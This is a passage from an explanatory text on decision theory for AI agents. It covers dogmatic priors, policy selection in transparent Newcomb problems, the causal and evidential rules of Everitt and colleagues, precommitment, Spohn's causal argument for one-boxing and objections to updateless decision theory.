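Here $\mu^\pi$ is the true distribution of histories when all agents follow their policies. Under $\lambda_{\text{dogmatic}}$, the agent receives zero reward forever after it first departs from its policy. Under $\lambda_{\text{random}}$, every action and percept is equally likely. The last part gives every history nonzero probability, so the agent has definite expectations even after events that the other two parts rule out.

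While the agent follows its policy, the true distribution dominates the mixture, and in the limit the agent's forecasts are exactly right. But $\mu^\pi$ gives any departure from the policy zero probability, so only the other two parts remain when the agent considers one. These parts assign the same probabilities up to the departure, and their weights have the ratio ε to ε². If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that a departure would bring zero reward forever. As ε shrinks, this approaches certainty, and the value the agent gives every departure approaches zero, the lowest possible reward. In the limit, following the policy is therefore at least as good as departing from it, with a tie if the policy also earns nothing.

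The construction resembles the dogmatic prior that keeps two Bayesian agents from learning to play matching pennies well, but it applies to every deterministic policy in every environment. In repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent could always take one box, always take both, or take one box only in prime-numbered rounds, and each policy would be optimal under some beliefs that fit everything the agent sees.

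The policies have to be deterministic. If an agent gives every action positive probability after every history, it has no off-path histories, so beliefs that fit its experience must be correct about all of its actions. Its policy can then be optimal only if it really is a best reply.

The proposition shows that suitable beliefs exist, not that an agent is likely to hold them. A designer would have to tailor the dogmatic part to the policy it protects, and an agent with a broad prior has no special reason to start with it. Copying is harder to dismiss, because its program is short and doesn't refer to the agent's policy. Meulemans and colleagues take the proposition as a reason why agents need robust exploration. In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, though, an agent that explores successfully learns that its present action has no effect on the prediction or on its twin, and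 it then earns less if it cares only about the current round.

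## Choosing a whole policy instead of one action at a time

An agent may take one box in Newcomb's problem because it believes its action fills the box, or because it treats its action as evidence that the box is full. It loses both reasons if it can see inside the box before choosing, but *policy selection* can still lead it to take one box. Under this rule, an agent chooses the whole policy with the best expected outcome, taking into account that predictions of the agent depend on the policy, and then follows it.

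### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent. In the version that *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes, the predictor puts the million in the large box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing both boxes full. The prediction doesn't depend on what the agent would do if it saw the large box empty.

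A CDT agent that sees that the large box is full takes both boxes, because it then gets 1,001,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000. An EDT agent does the same, because it already knows what the box contains and its action gives it no further evidence. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) points out that the predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so both agents get 1,000 dollars.

A deterministic policy for this problem has two parts, one for each thing the agent may see. If the predictor is perfect, the four possible policies earn:

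| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Large box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full | 1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Full | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | 1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Empty | 0 |

An agent that chooses a policy from this table in advance gets 1,000,000 dollars. The first two policies are equally good because the agent never sees an empty box. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, "take one if full, both if empty" is better, because it collects 1,000 dollars when the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. This policy beats always taking both if the predictor is more than about 50.03% accurate.

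To get this result, the policy selector gives up 1,000 dollars that it can see and could safely take. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent that sees a full box and reasons that if it were to take both boxes, it would probably be seeing an empty one. A causal theorist will object that the box is visibly full, but agents who would take the extra 1,000 dollars rarely see a full box in the first place.

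The copying environment requires an opaque box, so belief in copying can't lead reflective AIXI to take one box here. Reflective AIXI could still believe that the visible million will vanish if it takes both boxes, but that is a much odder hypothesis.

### Three rules for choosing over time

Everitt and colleagues extend CDT and EDT to agents that act repeatedly. Their agent has a model $\mu$ that gives joint probabilities for a hidden state $s$, the agent's actions and its percepts. The model has to give every action a positive probability, because an agent can't condition on an action it considers impossible. The agent cares about the total utility it receives over a fixed lifetime.

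All their rules value a policy $\pi$ in the same way. After history $h$ and action $a$, the value is the expected utility of the next percept $e$ plus the value of continuing with $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(ha)=\sum_e p(e)\,\bigl(u(e)+V^\pi(hae)\bigr)$$

Here $V^\pi(hae)$ is the value of taking the action that $\pi$ prescribes after $hae$, and it is zero at the end of the agent's life. The rules differ in the probability $p(e)$:

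| Rule | $p(e)$ | What the agent uses as evidence about $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $\mu(e\mid h,a)$ | The history and the present action |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(e\mid h,a,\pi_{\text{later}})$ | The history, the present action and the later actions that $\pi$ prescribes |
| Causal | $\mu(e\mid h,\text{do}(a))$ | The history only |

$\text{do}(a)$ means that the agent imagines setting the action from outside, which leaves its beliefs about $s$ unchanged. A separate policy-causal rule would be redundant, because Everitt and colleagues prove that also intervening on later actions doesn't change the probability of the next percept, since an intervention provides no evidence.

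They also require a policy to be *time consistent*, meaning that after every history, the action it prescribes has the highest value under the agent's own rule at that point. This requirement matters in their example "Newcomb with looking", in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The model gives a full box a probability of one half, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The four simplest policies have these values in dollars:

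| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

In the third row, the action-evidential agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, so it expects 500,000 dollars. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to take one box as evidence that the box is full, so it expects 990,000 dollars. But the plan isn't time consistent, because once the agent sees what is in the box, it knows that taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more, whether the box is full or empty.

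Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look. By their own estimates, the action-evidential agent would pay up to 489,000 dollars to avoid looking, and the policy-evidential agent up to 979,000. The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks. Everitt and colleagues consider it best to take one box and be indifferent to looking, but none of the rules leads to this behavior. With transparent boxes, the agent can't refuse to look, so even the policy-evidential agent takes both. Under policy selection, by contrast, the agent never reconsiders its choice after an observation.

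The two evidential rules lead to different choices in a longer version of the kitten problem. The agent can first see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 but removes the parasite, which would otherwise lower it by 10. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at −3.5, because it takes its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. This difference depends on a detail of the model. An agent that is already ill gets a second, meaningless choice between two equally likely actions, and conditioning on the policy halves the weight of that history just because the policy picks one of them. Without the meaningless choice, the policy-evidential agent would value skipping the doctor at −5.1 and would see the doctor too.

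The causal agent's choice also depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. A modeller can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probability of any action or percept. The causal agent then has nothing to hold fixed, and Everitt and colleagues show that it chooses exactly as the action-evidential agent does, so it would take one box in ordinary Newcomb. They know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

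### Comparing policies with a reflective oracle

Policy selection can use the same oracle as the one-shot agent. Suppose the world program calls the agent's program $A$ with an observation as input. With transparent boxes, the predictor calls $A(\text{full})$ and sets the contents $c$, and the agent then sees $c$ and acts:

$$c=\begin{cases}\text{full} & \text{if } A(\text{full})=\text{one box}\\ \text{empty} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad W()=\text{pay}(c,A(c))$$

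For each candidate policy $\pi$, let $W_\pi$ be the same program with $\pi(o)$ in place of every call $A(o)$. This extends the linked program, which put one action in place of both calls in ordinary Newcomb. To compare two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the agent queries the oracle about the one-shot agent's comparison machine $E$, with the expected utilities of $W_\pi$ and $W_{\pi'}$ in place of the values of two actions. It then compares the winner with the next candidate. For "take one if full, both if empty" against "always take both", $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.999, so the oracle must favour the first. Three queries are enough for the four policies, but the number of policies grows quickly. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 1,024.

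Once the designer has replaced every call to $A$, $W_\pi$ no longer refers to the agent. This removes the circularity that made a reflective oracle necessary for the act-only agent. The oracle is still useful when the world contains other agents that call it.

The agent has to compare whole policies, because improving one response at a time can leave it with a worse policy than the best one available. Suppose it acts once when it sees a red light and once when it sees a green one. It earns 1 if it chooses A both times, 0.5 if it chooses B both times, and nothing otherwise. If it starts from "always B", changing either response alone reduces its payoff to zero.

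The agent can also lose payoff when policies tie. For example, a world might call the agent twice with the same observation and give a payoff of 1 if the two answers match. "Always A" and "always B" both get 1. But if the agent repeats the tied comparison at each call, the oracle may answer differently each time, and the agent can lose half its expected payoff. $W_\pi$ doesn't show this loss because it uses the same policy for every call.

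The agent could avoid the problem by choosing a policy once and recording it for all later calls. This works in a world program that halts, but reflective AIXI's hypotheses include programs that make infinitely many calls and never halt. The oracle supplies an output for such a program without recording which answers the agent gave inside it, so the agent's later behaviour may contradict those answers. Reflective AIXI also faces unlimited histories, so it can't go through a finite list of policies.

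Policies that randomize can also be candidates, provided that each call draws its own action. In Death in Damascus with the travel cost, policy selection then picks the best randomizing policy, which earns slightly more than the act-only agent's policy.

### Which calls belong to the agent

This procedure requires the designer to specify which parts of the world program count as calls to the agent. If the predictor in the ordinary Newcomb problem runs a rewritten version of $A$ and the designer replaces only literal calls to $A$, the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000 dollars, just as under CDT.

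Some calls are also hard to find. A predictor may query the oracle about a machine that contains $A$ without running $A$, so the designer has to make the replacement inside the query. No general method can recognize every program that behaves like $A$, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. Replacing every program that returns the same answer as $A$ would wrongly include programs that agree with it only by coincidence.

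AIXI avoids the question because it interacts with its world only through a fixed exchange of actions and percepts. *Embedded Agency* describes this as assuming that the agent is made of different stuff from its environment. If the agent is part of the world, nothing in the world marks where its decision matters. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graphs leave out the logical link between an agent and an opponent running the same source code.

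### Precommitment

A causal agent that can act before the prediction has good reason to remove its own option of taking both boxes. If it keeps the option, it will take both, and a perfect predictor will leave it with 1,000 dollars. If it removes the option, it will get 1,000,000 dollars, so it gains by paying any price below 999,000 dollars to do so. Once the predictor has either filled the box or left it empty, the same agent would have to be paid 1,000 dollars to give up the option.

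Everitt and colleagues formalize a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can pay 300,000 dollars, before the prediction, to sign a contract that makes it pay another 2,000 dollars if it takes both boxes. Once it has signed, it does better by taking one box. The causal agent signs because it values signing and taking one box at 700,000 dollars, and refusing and taking both at 501,000. Both evidential agents refuse because they expect 990,000 dollars without the contract.

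This causal agent would pay only 499,000 dollars for the contract, because its model initially gives the box equal chances of being full or empty. An agent that foresees its own two-boxing and the predictor's response would pay up to the higher limit of 999,000 dollars.

### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing for decades before changing his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that a causal decision theorist can take one box without any contract. Since neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, the correlation between them must come from a common cause. Ellery Eells proposed in 1982 that some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's beliefs and desires. On Eells's account, an agent that knows its own mind learns nothing new from its act, so it takes both boxes.

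Spohn proposes instead that the common cause is the agent's decision. A decision to take one box leads the predictor to fill that box and later leads the agent to take it. Each cause comes before its effect. An agent that compares the two possible decisions by their effects finds that deciding to take one box leads to 1,000,000 dollars and deciding to take both leads to 1,000.

Spohn finds the argument even clearer in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A scientist offers you 10,000 dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink, so you can't intend to at midnight. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the reward and the drinking, and the money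 is worth the illness. Spohn thinks that really deciding includes refusing to reconsider.

The argument doesn't turn CDT into EDT. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that someone with the desire may smoke. He advises against smoking only if the desire itself causes the cancer.

Spohn himself raises the objection that Newcomb's agent starts deliberating in front of the boxes, after the prediction, so the decision comes too late to cause the prediction. He replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this by deliberating, much as people have beliefs about whether there are polar bears in Africa before anyone asks. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

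The reply is least convincing for an agent without such a commitment that wants to know what to do now. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both boxes in realistic scenarios where a predictor examines the participants before they see the boxes. For an oracle agent, the common cause is its source code, which the designer wrote before the predictor ran it. Spohn's argument then gives the designer a causal reason to write a one-boxing program, and writing one is a form of precommitment.

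### Objections to never updating

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is policy selection that always uses the agent's original beliefs. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Wyeth illustrates it with a perfect predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor offers the agent 10 dollars. On heads, it pays the agent 1,000 dollars only if the agent would have refused the 10. Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth 500 dollars on average and a policy of accepting is worth 5, so a UDT agent refuses even after seeing the coin land on tails.

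An agent that knew about this game beforehand would want to commit to refusing. Supporters of UDT conclude that if other agents would turn themselves into policy selectors at the first opportunity, designers might as well build policy selectors from the start. A policy selector would have no need to rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for several versions of UDT on when agents keep their properties over time in this way.

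Wyeth replies that an agent has reason to bind its future choices but not to ignore what it already knows. If it first learns that the coin landed on tails and only then hears about the game, taking the 10 dollars seems best. A UDT agent with a prior as broad as AIXI's would make sacrifices to benefit worlds that its designers already know don't exist. Wyeth compares these sacrifices to a tax. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives false hypotheses less weight as evidence comes in, but a UDT agent keeps choosing by its original prior forever.

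*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a predictor that asks for 100 dollars every week because of the same coin toss. A UDT agent never stops paying, and after a hundred weeks it has paid 10,000 dollars. It would also keep paying if the predictor used a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin, even though the alternative would then never have been logically possible. This conflicts with the standard that Thompson samplers meet, under which an agent's expected shortfall in its true environment shrinks to zero, because the UDT agent could do better every week by not paying.

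Wyeth recommends that agents keep updating at least until they know as much as their designers, and only then commit to policies. An agent that commits after learning the rules of transparent Newcomb, but before the prediction, still gets the million. Wyeth doubts that this matters much in practice, because he thinks the real world contains essentially no Newcomb-like problems. Everitt and colleagues think that imperfect predictors make such problems fairly common.
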